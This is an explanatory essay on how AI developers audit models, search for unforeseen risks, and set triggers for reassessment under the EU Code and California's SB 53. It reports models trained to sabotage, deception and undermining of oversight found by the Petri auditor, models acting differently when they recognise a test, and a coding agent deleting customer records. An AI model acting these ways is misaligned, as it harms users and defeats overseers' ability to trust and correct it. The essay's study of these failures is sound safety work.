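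The auditor also knew that every model had a hidden behaviour, which a real auditor wouldn't know, and its nine wrong guesses carried no penalty. In practice, somebody has to investigate every false lead. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) therefore included harmless models in its test of Anthropic's own auditing methods. A person working with an automated agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of the two benign ones. This is encouraging, but a method that catches only half of such models would still catch all three one time in eight. The researchers also hadn't trained the saboteurs to conceal what they were doing, and they limit their conclusion to overt sabotage.

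Even in a blind exercise, the organisers know the flaw, and all 14 behaviours are ones that AI safety researchers already worry about. The exercise therefore measures how well auditors find problems that other people have thought of. A company has good reason to distrust its audits if the auditors miss most of these behaviours, but even if they find nearly all of them, it still knows little about problems that would have surprised the organisers too.

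### Automated searches

Automated auditing tools look for problems that nobody planted in advance. The best known is Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. It uses three AI models, which *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) calls the auditor, the target and the judge. A researcher writes a "seed instruction" that describes a situation, and the auditor invents the details, including the users, files and software tools. The auditor talks to the target over many turns and can go back to an earlier point to try another approach. The judge then scores the conversation, and researchers read the ones that look most interesting.

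The seeds vary widely. In one, the auditor plays a hospital patient who believes their doctor is poisoning them. In another, it has to get the target to misbehave while communicating only with up and down arrows. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) reports deception, cooperation with misuse and attempts to undermine oversight in runs of 111 seeds with 14 models.

Some models also tried to report wrongdoing by the fictional organisations they worked for. Anthropic's researchers read the conversations, identified four factors that might influence this behaviour, and tested them in controlled variations. Models sometimes tried to report even explicitly harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. The researchers took this as a sign that the models respond partly to the structure of the story. A threat model that assumes models report their employers only after recognising serious harm would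 need revising.

The seeds affect how open such a search is, because people write them with particular behaviours in mind. Anthropic found that current models aren't especially good at inventing strategies from scratch, and that Petri works best with specific instructions. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave their auditor 50 conversations that Petri had produced from a standard set of seeds, its overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. Its successes rose from 17 to 41 out of 64 audits for models that defer too readily to users, but fell from 60 to 37 for a hidden behaviour concerning animal welfare. The researchers blamed the standard seeds, which mostly involve opportunities for high-stakes sabotage. The seeds had brought their writers' threat model into a tool meant for open-ended discovery.

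Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds, on subjects such as collusion between AI agents and conflicts between professional duties and ethics. It recommends that seed writers start with a broad list of ideas, including implausible ones, and asks outsiders to contribute. Yu and colleagues also recommend outside contributions to benchmarks, through a public portal where people can submit findings and get credit. Such contributions are probably the best way to widen the search, if the contributors don't all draw on the same papers.

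Anthropic also made the scenarios more realistic by moving the opportunities for misconduct to later in the conversation and surrounding them with routine material. Several models then took less unprompted initiative. When the researchers read the conversations, they found that some models had missed the opportunity, so a lower score may show only that a model didn't notice it.

Reading Petri's scores as rates of misbehaviour is also risky. If 10 of 100 seeds give a model a chance to lie and it lies in 5, the average is 5%. Add another 100 seeds that offer no such chance, and the average falls to 2.5% although the model hasn't changed. Anthropic says the scores are rarely useful in absolute terms, though comparisons between models generally are. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) notes that the auditor model's abilities also limit how good an audit can be. *Audit tools of the trade* adds that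 the results can depend on the background material the auditor receives. A researcher who wants to know how often a behaviour occurs should therefore vary the auditor and its instructions as well as the target.

Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, in May 2026. According to Anthropic, a new add-on called Dish can run Petri's tests with the instructions and surrounding software that a model would have in real use. This lets evaluators check assumptions about a deployment, such as which files the model can reach, that they couldn't check by testing the model by itself.

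### Testers from outside the company

A company's own testers tend to share its ideas about what could go wrong. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results that August. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o3, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

Each company used tests it had designed with its own models in mind, and some results showed how much a safety score depends on what the tester counts. On OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, so they made few false statements but were less useful. They would have ranked highly if the tester counted only false statements, but not if the tester counted correct answers. In Anthropic's simulations of misuse, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude models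 to help with harmful requests.

Anthropic used automated auditing agents in the exchange and says anyone can approximately recreate its results with Petri's first 111 seeds. This lets a third party question the tests as well as the models. But two companies that recruit from the same field and read the same research may make many of the same assumptions, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between testers with different backgrounds.

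Reviewers can also examine a company's argument instead of its AI model. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues assessed the risk that Anthropic's deployed models would act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe, and judged it "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

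METR's reviewers received the unredacted report, an unredacted draft of the internal review and written answers to their questions. They also interviewed key employees. The draft review let them see what doubts Anthropic's staff had raised. This access is valuable because outsiders usually see only the company's finished argument, but it could also steer the reviewers toward doubts that insiders already have. They could guard against this by writing down their own objections before reading the internal ones. The overlap between the two lists would then help them estimate how many objections both had missed, as in capture-recapture.

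A published review gives the reviewers' final conclusions but may not show what they changed. If a company corrects its draft after a reviewer objects, readers of the final version may never learn that there was a problem. A log of objections and the resulting edits would show whether the reviewers had changed a conclusion, a piece of evidence or only some wording.

Independence is harder to arrange than access. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits which found that the developer often chose and paid the assessor of a supposedly external audit, decided its scope and could sometimes block publication of bad results. Control over scope matters most when testing a threat model, because an assessor hired to determine whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold has no obvious place to report that the threshold concerns the wrong ability. Proposed remedies include pooled funding,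 a list of auditors that a regulator assigns in rotation, and a legal right to publish critical findings. Ziosi and colleagues say that enforcing these safeguards is an unsolved problem.

### Starting from the loss

Engineers can use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, to search for missing scenarios before they run any test. The method is based on the observation that accidents can happen even when every part works as designed, because people and machines send each other commands based on an incorrect model of the situation. Leveson and John Thomas's 2018 handbook divides the method into four steps.

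After the coding agent deleted the customer records, the company began requiring a person's approval for any command that changes a database.

The analysts first define the loss they want to prevent and then the hazard, without mentioning an attacker in either. The loss is that customers permanently lose their records. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that could lead to the loss under bad conditions. Here the hazard is that the agent can change the live database without anyone properly checking the change first.

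In the second step they draw a diagram of who controls what, and what information comes back. The programmer gives the agent a task, the agent proposes a command, the approver allows or refuses it, and the database carries it out. The approver learns what the command will do by reading the agent's summary.

Next the analysts take each order in the diagram and ask how it could be unsafe. STPA has four standard possibilities, which they apply here to the approver's decision:

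| How an order can be unsafe | The approver's decision |
|---|---|
| Somebody fails to give it | The approver ignores a request to restore lost records from a backup |
| Somebody gives it when it does harm | The approver allows a deletion of live records |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The approver allows a deletion before the backup has finished |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The approver grants permission for an hour's work and forgets to end it |

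In the last step they work out how each of these could happen. The second row, for example, could happen at a company whose test and live databases have names that differ by one letter. The agent mixes them up and writes "delete old test data" in its summary. The approver reads this carefully, finds it sensible and clicks "yes". The customers' records are lost even though nobody has attacked the system or broken a rule and no component has failed.

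This gives the analysts a new scenario and a remedy, which is to have the approval screen take the database's name and the number of affected records from the database itself rather than from the agent. They can also run a new test, in which they show approvers a set of requests whose summaries don't match the commands and count how many the approvers catch.

The method can only work with what the analysts put into it. If a contractor has a separate password to the live database and nobody includes her in the diagram, none of the four steps will add her. Somebody also has to list the losses, so a company that lists only damage to its customers won't find harm to anyone else. A full analysis can produce hundreds of scenarios, with no probabilities to help the company decide which matter most.

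STPA also suits a particular deployment better than a general-purpose model, because the developer of a model doesn't know which databases its customers will connect or who will approve the commands. Ziosi and colleagues similarly note that engineers designed older hazard-analysis methods for systems with clear boundaries and predictable behaviour. They also find that many companies' frameworks concentrate on what a model can do and pay less systematic attention to how people set it up and use it. A developer could still apply STPA to a few typical deployments and its customers could analyse the rest, but someone would have to tell the customers that they were responsible for this.

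### Defeaters in a safety case

A safety case gives reviewers specific claims to challenge. One claim in the coding agent's safety case was that approvers stop requests to send data to suspicious addresses. Suppose the evidence is a log in which approvers spend an average of 20 seconds on each request.

In their 2015 work on what they called eliminative argumentation, John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon University distinguished three kinds of defeater. A reviewer can attack the claim directly by finding a suspicious address that somebody approved. A reviewer can attack the evidence, for example by pointing out that the log includes time when the approver was at lunch with the window open. Or a reviewer can accept the log and the 20 seconds but attack the inference from them, because a person can look at a screen that long and still click "yes" out of habit.

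To test the suspicion about habit, the company mixes 50 fake requests, all to suspicious addresses, in with the real ones over a month. The approvers refuse 31, or 62%, so the defeater stands and the claim fails. The company finds that each approver handles 200 requests a day, most of them trivial, and changes the filter so that only 10 a day need a decision. When it repeats the test, the approvers refuse 49 of 50. If the fake requests are as hard to spot as real ones, the company can be fairly confident that the true refusal rate is above 90%.

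The company can now mark the defeater as resolved, but it also has to change the argument. "Approvers stop suspicious requests" becomes "approvers refuse at least nine in ten suspicious requests". This weaker claim is not enough to show that passwords can't leave the network, so the company needs another safeguard behind the approvers. The company should also record that the result holds for about 10 requests a day, so that somebody rechecks it if the number goes back up.

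Leveson, a long-standing sceptic of safety cases, argued in a 2011 paper on their use in certification and regulation that they invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes or wants to show. Engineers whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence of safety and find some. She argued that they should try to show that the system is unsafe. The Nimrod safety case fits her description closely, because it was written on the assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway.

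Advocates of defeaters, such as the assurance researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, accept that confirmation bias is a danger. To counter it, they recommend that the people writing a safety case record in it every serious objection and their answer, and that independent challengers look for more objections. The fake requests in the example are the kind of attempt to prove a claim wrong that Leveson asks for, and the company ran them because someone had written down a doubt that it then had to answer.

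The remedy deals with only part of her objection, because a reviewer needs a claim to attack, and a safety case about stolen passwords contains no claim about deleted records. A reviewer could add the general defeater that the list of hazards may be incomplete. This will always be true, so nobody can resolve it, and a team could easily enter it in every safety case and forget about it. The defeater becomes useful if the company ties it to work such as an STPA of each new deployment or a week of open-ended auditing.

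It also matters who decides that a defeater is resolved. If the managers who want to release the product can decide this, even a safety case with 80 resolved defeaters may be an example of probative blindness. A company could reduce this danger by letting only the challenger close a defeater and by publishing the ones that remain open. Defeaters answer much of Leveson's objection if challengers have that authority, but the objection remains strong if they can only comment.

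### Blind spots that testers share

Seeds, planted flaws, lists of losses and defeaters all come from people trying to imagine what could go wrong. If these people all learned the subject from the same taxonomy, they are likely to overlook the same things, so several tests that find no problems may provide little more evidence than one. A company could include some testers who have never seen its taxonomy, such as customer support staff or people who do the job that the AI system will take over. Their reports would be harder to sort, and many would be about minor annoyances, but they would be less likely to repeat what the safety team already knows.

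Automated auditors may make the problem worse, because developers train them on much of the same text as the models they examine. Anthropic used five models from three companies as auditors and judges in its first Petri study, and still found slight evidence that some judges favoured models from their own family. Mixing models from different companies helps with favouritism, but not with a danger missing from all of their training data. Many capable models can also recognise a test and change their behaviour, so even in a well-chosen scenario a model may behave safely when it wouldn't in ordinary use.

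## Rules that say when an assessment must be reopened

The coding agent's approvers refused 49 of 50 fake requests when they received about 10 requests a day. The company doesn't know how many they would refuse at 40 a day, or whether they would recognise a dangerous request after the agent gets a new tool. Any assessment depends on conditions like these, so laws and company frameworks specify when developers must reassess. Some rules set a review date, while others apply when a developer changes a model or an incident occurs. A developer can also write a lapse condition, which names in advance an event after which its decision is no longer valid.

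### What the law requires

The most detailed rules are in the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which independent experts wrote to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but the European Commission lets signatories show compliance by following the Code. In September 2026 the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta was not on the list, so it has to show compliance another way. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and enforcement was due to begin a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

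Under the Code, a company's framework covers all its most advanced models, while a model report covers one model and explains why its risks are acceptable. Signatories with models in scope must also state in the report the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that explanation would no longer hold.

| What happens | What the company must redo | When |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve months pass | The assessment of its framework | At least every 12 months |
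| A serious incident, a near miss or a change in risk undermines the framework | The assessment of its framework | Without waiting for the 12 months to end |
| Six months pass | The risk assessment and report for its most capable models | At least every six months, with three exceptions |
| The company changes a model in a way that undermines the report | The model's risk assessment and report | Before the changed model goes on the market |
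| An incident, a better test method or a lapse condition undermines the report | The model's risk assessment and report | Within "a reasonable amount of time" |

A company can skip the six-monthly update if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed.

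In a framework assessment, the company asks whether its processes suit the way people use its models now and will probably use them over the next 12 months. It also records any times it broke its own rules. A full risk assessment of a model starts again from the list of risks. The company writes scenarios, runs tests, estimates the probability and severity of harm, and decides whether the result is acceptable. The tests must include open-ended ones that look for unexpected behaviour, which may reveal scenarios the company missed.

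However, the company may reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is "still appropriate". A team that considers its old scenarios appropriate can therefore reopen the assessment on time but make only a parameter update, by rerunning its tests and entering the new figures.

The company decides whether it has "reasonable grounds" to reopen an assessment, but outsiders can put pressure on it. The AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, receives model reports and updates, normally within five business days of an update. Companies can't redact these unless national security law requires it. They must also give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, and they normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. Published findings make it harder for a company to claim that it had no grounds to reopen the assessment.

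Companies approve updates through their own procedures. Under the Code, responsibilities count as well defined if, among other things, a board committee oversees risk management, an executive with no responsibility for research or products monitors it, and an internal audit function checks it. The public gets much less information than the AI Office. The Code requires companies to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and companies may remove sensitive material. The summary of a model report must describe the results and safeguards in general terms, but it doesn't have to include the lapse conditions.

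California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in effect since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Large developers are those with annual revenue above $500 million (California State Assembly committee analysis). A developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Act doesn't define "material modification" (DLA Piper, 2025), so developers have some freedom to decide which changes they must explain.

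The statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, lets developers redact trade secrets and details that could endanger security. They must describe and justify what they remove, as far as those concerns permit, and they must keep the unredacted text for five years. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

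### Triggers that somebody has to notice

If a model becomes more dangerous on a random day, a company that reviews it every six months will take three months on average to reassess it, and a company that reviews it yearly will take six. Rules that require a review after certain events can shorten the wait, but only if somebody recognises the event, while scheduled reviews happen even when nobody has noticed a problem.

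Companies combine scheduled reviews with reviews triggered by changes in circumstances. OpenAI and Meta promise to review their frameworks at least once a year, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets intervals for its risk reports. Meta also publishes a "preparedness report" with each major release and promises to update it promptly when a change in circumstances "materially alters our previous risk assessment". Somebody has to redo at least part of the assessment to know whether a change has altered it. Meta's two examples of such changes are a major incident and giving a model more freedom or wider access, such as by openly releasing a previously closed model. These are easier to apply because people can observe them without first judging the risk.

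Small changes can also add up. Suppose Meta trains a released model further five times, and each round adds 8% to the computing power used so far. Comparing each version with the one before would show an increase of only 8% every time, but by the fifth round the total would be 1.08⁵, or about 1.47 times the original. Meta's rule accounts for this by comparing the computing power with that of the last version that had a published report. Meta doesn't say how large an increase has to be to count as "substantial".

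Meta's rule for other changes is weaker. When Meta makes a "non-material" change to a model's training, software or tools, it presumes that the model's risk rating stays the same, even if the change increases a dangerous ability. Several such changes could add up to a large one, and the framework contains no rule for assessing their combined effect. Meta could fix this by testing each version against the last one it fully assessed.

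OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework follows the Code closely, but its wording is looser in places. The Code's first exception to the six-monthly update applies if the model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances have not changed". OpenAI promises only to "determine whether to update" a report every six months, and it considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed". If OpenAI let a model send email on behalf of its users, the model's capabilities would stay the same, but its affordances, meaning what it has the access and tools to do, would change. OpenAI's exception could then apply even though the Code's first exception would not.

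OpenAI separately gives new uses and integrations that "materially increase risk" as an example of a reason to update a report. But one purpose of a reassessment is to find out whether a new use or integration does that. The difference from the Code may not matter in practice, because OpenAI calls the document a public summary and, as a signatory, has committed to the Code's wording.

OpenAI's framework lists who can propose changes to it, including its Safety Advisory Group, its heads of safety and preparedness, its chief information security officer, its general counsel and its executive leadership. The legal department oversees the process and decides which updates are necessary. OpenAI then presents material updates to a board committee and to the board of its Irish company "for oversight", and publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days. An engineer or outside tester who finds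 a flaw in the threat model would have to persuade someone on the list to propose a change. Giving lawyers this role makes sense for checking legal compliance, but they are less well placed to judge whether the threat model has left something out.

### Incidents as triggers

Under the Code, near misses can be grounds for reopening an assessment, and so can incidents involving similar models from other companies. If one developer's agent deletes a customer's records, other developers may have grounds to examine their own agents before they do the same. They can do this only if they learn enough about the incident to see that it applies to them.

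Companies must also report serious incidents to the AI Office. The deadline depends on the harm, and starts when the company learns that its model was involved:

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights elsewhere | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
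| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The first report covers what happened, who suffered harm and what the company is doing about it. The company then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. It can leave the root cause analysis for the final report, which is due within 60 days of the resolution. The regulator gets the basic facts quickly, but the company may have to decide whether to reopen its assessment before it knows why the incident happened. If it waits for the root cause, the old assessment could stay in use for months.

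A discovery about one model can also affect the assessment of another. The Code allows a developer to skip parts of the process for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no more than slightly higher on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must not foresee any materially different scenario. If the reference model later loses its status, perhaps because someone finds a dangerous ability in it, the developer has six months to find another reference model or do the work it skipped. Six months is a long time if both models share the problem, but the developer must act sooner if it has other grounds to think the second model is unsafe.

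### A sample lapse condition

OpenAI promises to record foreseeable conditions under which its justification for a model "may no longer hold", with advice from its Safety Advisory Group and outside experts. Its framework doesn't give an example. For the coding agent, the company might write:

> Our approval of this agent assumes that approvers refuse at least nine in ten suspicious requests. The approval lapses if approvers handle an average of more than 20 requests each per day in any week, or if they refuse fewer than 45 of the 50 fake requests in a monthly test. It also lapses if the agent gets access to a tool, password or database that it did not have when approved, or uses a password that its task did not require. Any employee may report a lapse to the head of security, who disconnects the agent the same day. Before reconnecting it, the company must review its list of scenarios, repeat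 the affected tests and get the signature of a reviewer who does not work for the product manager. The company will publish the reason and the outcome within 30 days.

Suppose two more programming teams start using the agent in March, and the average rises from 10 requests a day to 34. This meets the first condition, so the head of security disconnects the agent, even though no data has leaked and the next monthly test is two weeks away. The company repeats the test at the new workload. The approvers refuse 41 of 50 fake requests (82%), so the claim in the safety case is no longer true.

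If the company reran only this test, it would probably add approvers until the figure recovered. But it also has to review its scenarios, and it learns that one of the new teams maintains the payment system. The agent could now send money to the wrong account, a scenario nobody had listed. The company adds this scenario to the threat model, which is a structural revision, and designs a test for it.

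The cutoff of 45 is a compromise between false alarms and missed declines. If the approvers' true refusal rate is 95%, they will still score below 45 in about 4% of tests by chance, so the company will reopen its assessment unnecessarily about once every two years. If the true rate falls to 80%, a single test will detect the drop about 95% of the time. But if it slips only to 88%, just below what the safety case claims, a single test will miss the drop about 44% of the time. Using more fake requests would make the test more sensitive, but would take up more of the approvers' time.

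The first three conditions cover changes the company expects might cause trouble. The fourth is broader, and the company could go further by adding "anyone sees the agent do something that no scenario describes". This would cause more false alarms, but it would let people report problems the team had not foreseen.

Someone also has to check whether a lapse condition has been met. If nobody counts the requests, the limit of 20 a day has no effect. If the condition had said "a significant increase in workload" instead of setting a number, the product manager could have argued in March that 34 requests a day was still manageable.

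### Promises to update and evidence of updating

Most independent gradings cover what companies have promised. Stelling and colleagues' December 2025 evaluation found almost no commitments to look for new kinds of risk. This makes scheduled reviews less useful, because a company with no process for finding new risks may just reassess the old ones every six months.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares companies' published policies with the Code's measures on governance. It found no public safety framework for several companies. xAI's framework didn't define how the company makes deployment decisions, and it allowed a model's expected benefits to outweigh a risk that a benchmark had identified. Even a trigger that works perfectly might therefore not affect whether xAI releases the model. The comparison can't show whether companies without a published framework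 still reassess their models, or whether companies with one follow it.

Meta's rewording of its first cyber outcome is some evidence that companies do update their documents. But a new version doesn't show whether a review date, a test result or a change of policy prompted the revision. The Code therefore requires a changelog that explains how and why the company made each update, with a version number and a date. An entry such as "In May, testers found that the agent used passwords outside its task, so we added scenario 14" would be more useful than "updated to reflect current best practice", which doesn't identify what prompted the change.

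It is also too early to judge the yearly reviews under California's law. A developer covered since the Act took effect has until about the end of 2026 to complete one, so a missing review in October 2026 doesn't yet show that the developer has broken its promise.

### When review becomes a formality

A company can meet every deadline without learning anything if the same team rereads the same document each year, concludes that it is still adequate and changes only the date. Rae and Alexander's concept of probative blindness would apply if managers took this as new evidence that the company's models were safe. Templates can make the problem worse. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer and based mainly on the Code, includes a part on updating model reports. The template could save a small company a lot of work, but a company could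 also copy the text without deciding who will watch for the triggers.

Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) raises a related doubt about whether regulation centred on disclosure deals adequately with catastrophic risk. It scored SB 53 against ten principles for governing AI, using a four-level scale, and found only partial or vague alignment. Outsiders can criticise a published framework, but they can't tell from it whether the company noticed an event that should have reopened an assessment.

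A review may change nothing because the old assessment is still correct or because the review was a formality. To tell the difference, an auditor needs to look at what the reviewers did, such as whether they asked someone new to write scenarios, tested an old assumption or examined recent incidents at other companies. If their notes contain none of this, a finding of "no change" is weak evidence that the assessment is still correct.

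Auditors can check fairly directly whether a company follows its own triggers. Suppose an auditor picks 40 changes at random from a company's release log and finds that 8 met a written trigger. If the company reopened its assessment for only 5 of the 8, it missed three, and the auditor can ask why. The sample should come from the release log because a list of completed reassessments would leave out the three failures. The auditor could also plant a harmless trigger, such as a report of a near miss, and see whether it reaches the person who can reopen the assessment.

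Auditors can use some of the records and reports that the Code requires. Companies must keep detailed records of their evaluations for at least 10 years after a model goes on the market, and incident records for at least five years. Each model report must also include at least five random samples from every relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Someone reading those samples might notice behaviour that the scores don't measure.

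Judging whether the triggers are good is harder. One way is to take the problems people discovered after release and count how many would have met a lapse condition before they caused harm. If only 2 of 10 would have, the company should rewrite its conditions. An auditor who checks only whether the company followed its own rules would miss weak conditions. According to an earlier California State Assembly analysis, a bill would have required developers to get a yearly third-party audit of compliance with their own safety protocols from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to address opposition. A developer with weak protocols could have passed such an audit every year, although the audits would have caught developers that ignored strong ones.

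The rules need review too. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter recommend reviewing it regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in very rare cases. They wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, but warn that the AI Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk, 10²⁵ calculations in training, could soon cover hundreds of models. They also say that it is "nobody's job" at the AI Office to follow frontier AI developments and work out what they mean for the Office, and they ask for a dedicated unit to do this. In California, the Department of Technology recommends updates to the state Act's definitions each year, but they take effect only if the Legislature passes them.

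## How company frameworks have changed their lists of risks

Outsiders can't see a company's internal reviews, but they can compare successive versions of its framework. Persuasion is the most useful risk to follow because companies have disagreed about it. OpenAI tracked it from December 2023 and dropped it in April 2025. Google DeepMind added it in September 2025, and OpenAI listed it again in 2026 as "harmful manipulation".

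### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked four categories of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, which included a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help. OpenAI worried about persuasion because changing someone's mind usually takes a lot of human effort, such as a private conversation or a polished podcast, and a model could do it with almost none. According to The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently predicted that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman at general intelligence.

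OpenAI's beta framework rated persuasion on four levels. A Low model could write something about as persuasive as a poor article, and a Medium model could match an opinion piece from a reputable newspaper. A High model would be as effective as a "country-wide change agent" and could dramatically affect elections. A Critical model could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI promised not to release any model that still rated above Medium after safeguards.

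An evaluator could test for Medium by giving some people a newspaper's opinion piece and others one written by a model, then comparing how much each group's views changed. It is much harder to design a test that would show, before release, that a model could change the politics of a whole country.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, introduced five criteria that a risk must meet before the company tracks it:

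- **Plausible:** somebody can describe a causal path from the AI capability to a severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of, for example, 2021.
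- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or nobody could feasibly undo it.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but it didn't go through the criteria one by one. It pointed to its definition of severe harm and argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as laws and technical standards that show where a picture or video came from. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would instead rely on its rules for how models should behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying with its products, and investigations into misuse. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in Fortune, in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, that OpenAI would stop assessing models for persuasion before release.

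The severity criterion alone excludes much of what the beta version covered. OpenAI measures severe harm by deaths, injuries and financial losses. A propaganda campaign that swings a national election might not cause any of these directly, so it would qualify only if someone could show how the election could lead to mass casualties or enormous financial losses.

### What the critics said

In his post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought that only the fifth criterion gave a technical reason to exclude persuasion. He accepted the criterion's purpose, since a harm that people can repair after it starts needs less preparation. But he objected that people who have been persuaded may not want to repair anything, and that a model able to convince almost anyone of almost anything could also convince them that it wasn't dangerous.

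This objection is strong for a model at the beta's Critical level but fairly weak for one at Medium, because other people can answer an opinion piece. OpenAI's reply about society-wide solutions is stronger at Medium than at Critical. Labels on AI-generated videos might help against ordinary propaganda, but they would do little against a model that could talk nearly anyone into nearly anything. OpenAI could have addressed both points by tracking only the highest levels.

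Other critics thought the risk was growing. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that helps people detect AI-made political fakes, told Goldman and Kahn that the change was a mistake "given the increasing persuasive power of LLMs". Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics, objected that the danger depends on who is being persuaded, citing children and people in authoritarian states. Her point also matters for measurement, because a model that has little effect on the average adult could have a large effect on a lonely 13-year-old.

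Some people outside OpenAI also defended the change. A safety researcher who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously found it reasonable to handle persuasion through terms of service because, he said, persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and less clearly defined than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Persuasion can also do good, so a high persuasion score doesn't by itself show that a model is harmful. Goldman and Kahn mention research from Cornell and MIT in which conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories.

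*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique that is otherwise hard on the company, also supports the removal. Its writer worries somewhat about manipulation and deception, but much less about a model changing people's political views. The beta put all of these in one category, along with social engineering, which means tricking a particular person into something like giving away a password. Version 2 includes social engineering in its definition of long-range autonomy, and deception in its definition of undermining safeguards. OpenAI therefore kept part of the old category under other names, and the main thing it gave up was testing how well models change public opinion.

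The critics also disagreed about "unknown unknowns". In the beta, OpenAI said its list of risks was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised a continual process for finding new categories. Version 2 doesn't name such a process, though OpenAI still promises to review its categories periodically and when it learns something significant. Mowshowitz considers this a serious loss, because a company that waits until a danger is known has given up preparing for dangers it can't yet identify. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the removal of the category, arguing that it never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it.

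Both could be right. If OpenAI never did any searching under that heading, removing the heading changed little in practice. But the removal also took away a written promise that outsiders could have asked OpenAI to keep.

### Google DeepMind adds manipulation, and OpenAI lists it again

Google DeepMind's framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The first version, in May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research, according to a summary of Google DeepMind (2024) in the policy archive AGORA. The third version added a level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if people could misuse it to "systematically and substantially" change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in a way reasonably likely to cause severe harm.

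Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, justified adding a level for manipulation by citing Google DeepMind's own research on how generative AI manipulates people, but they did not report a particular result that prompted the addition. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) described the level as exploratory, because research on manipulation as a severe risk had only just begun, and warned that the level might change substantially.

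OpenAI gave the need for a response by society as a reason to handle persuasion outside its framework. Google DeepMind made a similar argument but kept manipulation on its list of risks. It wrote that manipulation does its harm relatively slowly and that society can defend itself, and gave these points as a reason not to require very expensive protection against theft of the model.

OpenAI tracks a risk only once it can measure it, while Google DeepMind listed manipulation before it had a settled way to measure it. OpenAI's rule keeps out vague categories that might create an impression of safety without testing, but it also gives a company less reason to develop tests for risks it doesn't track. Google DeepMind's approach encourages the company to develop a test, but the terms "substantially" and "severe scale" in its definition of the manipulation level leave it a lot of freedom to decide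 that no model has reached that level.

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework lists harmful manipulation as a risk, as the EU's Code of Practice requires, but cites no new evidence about persuasion. It sets out three tiers with examples for each of the other three risks but none for manipulation, and OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory".

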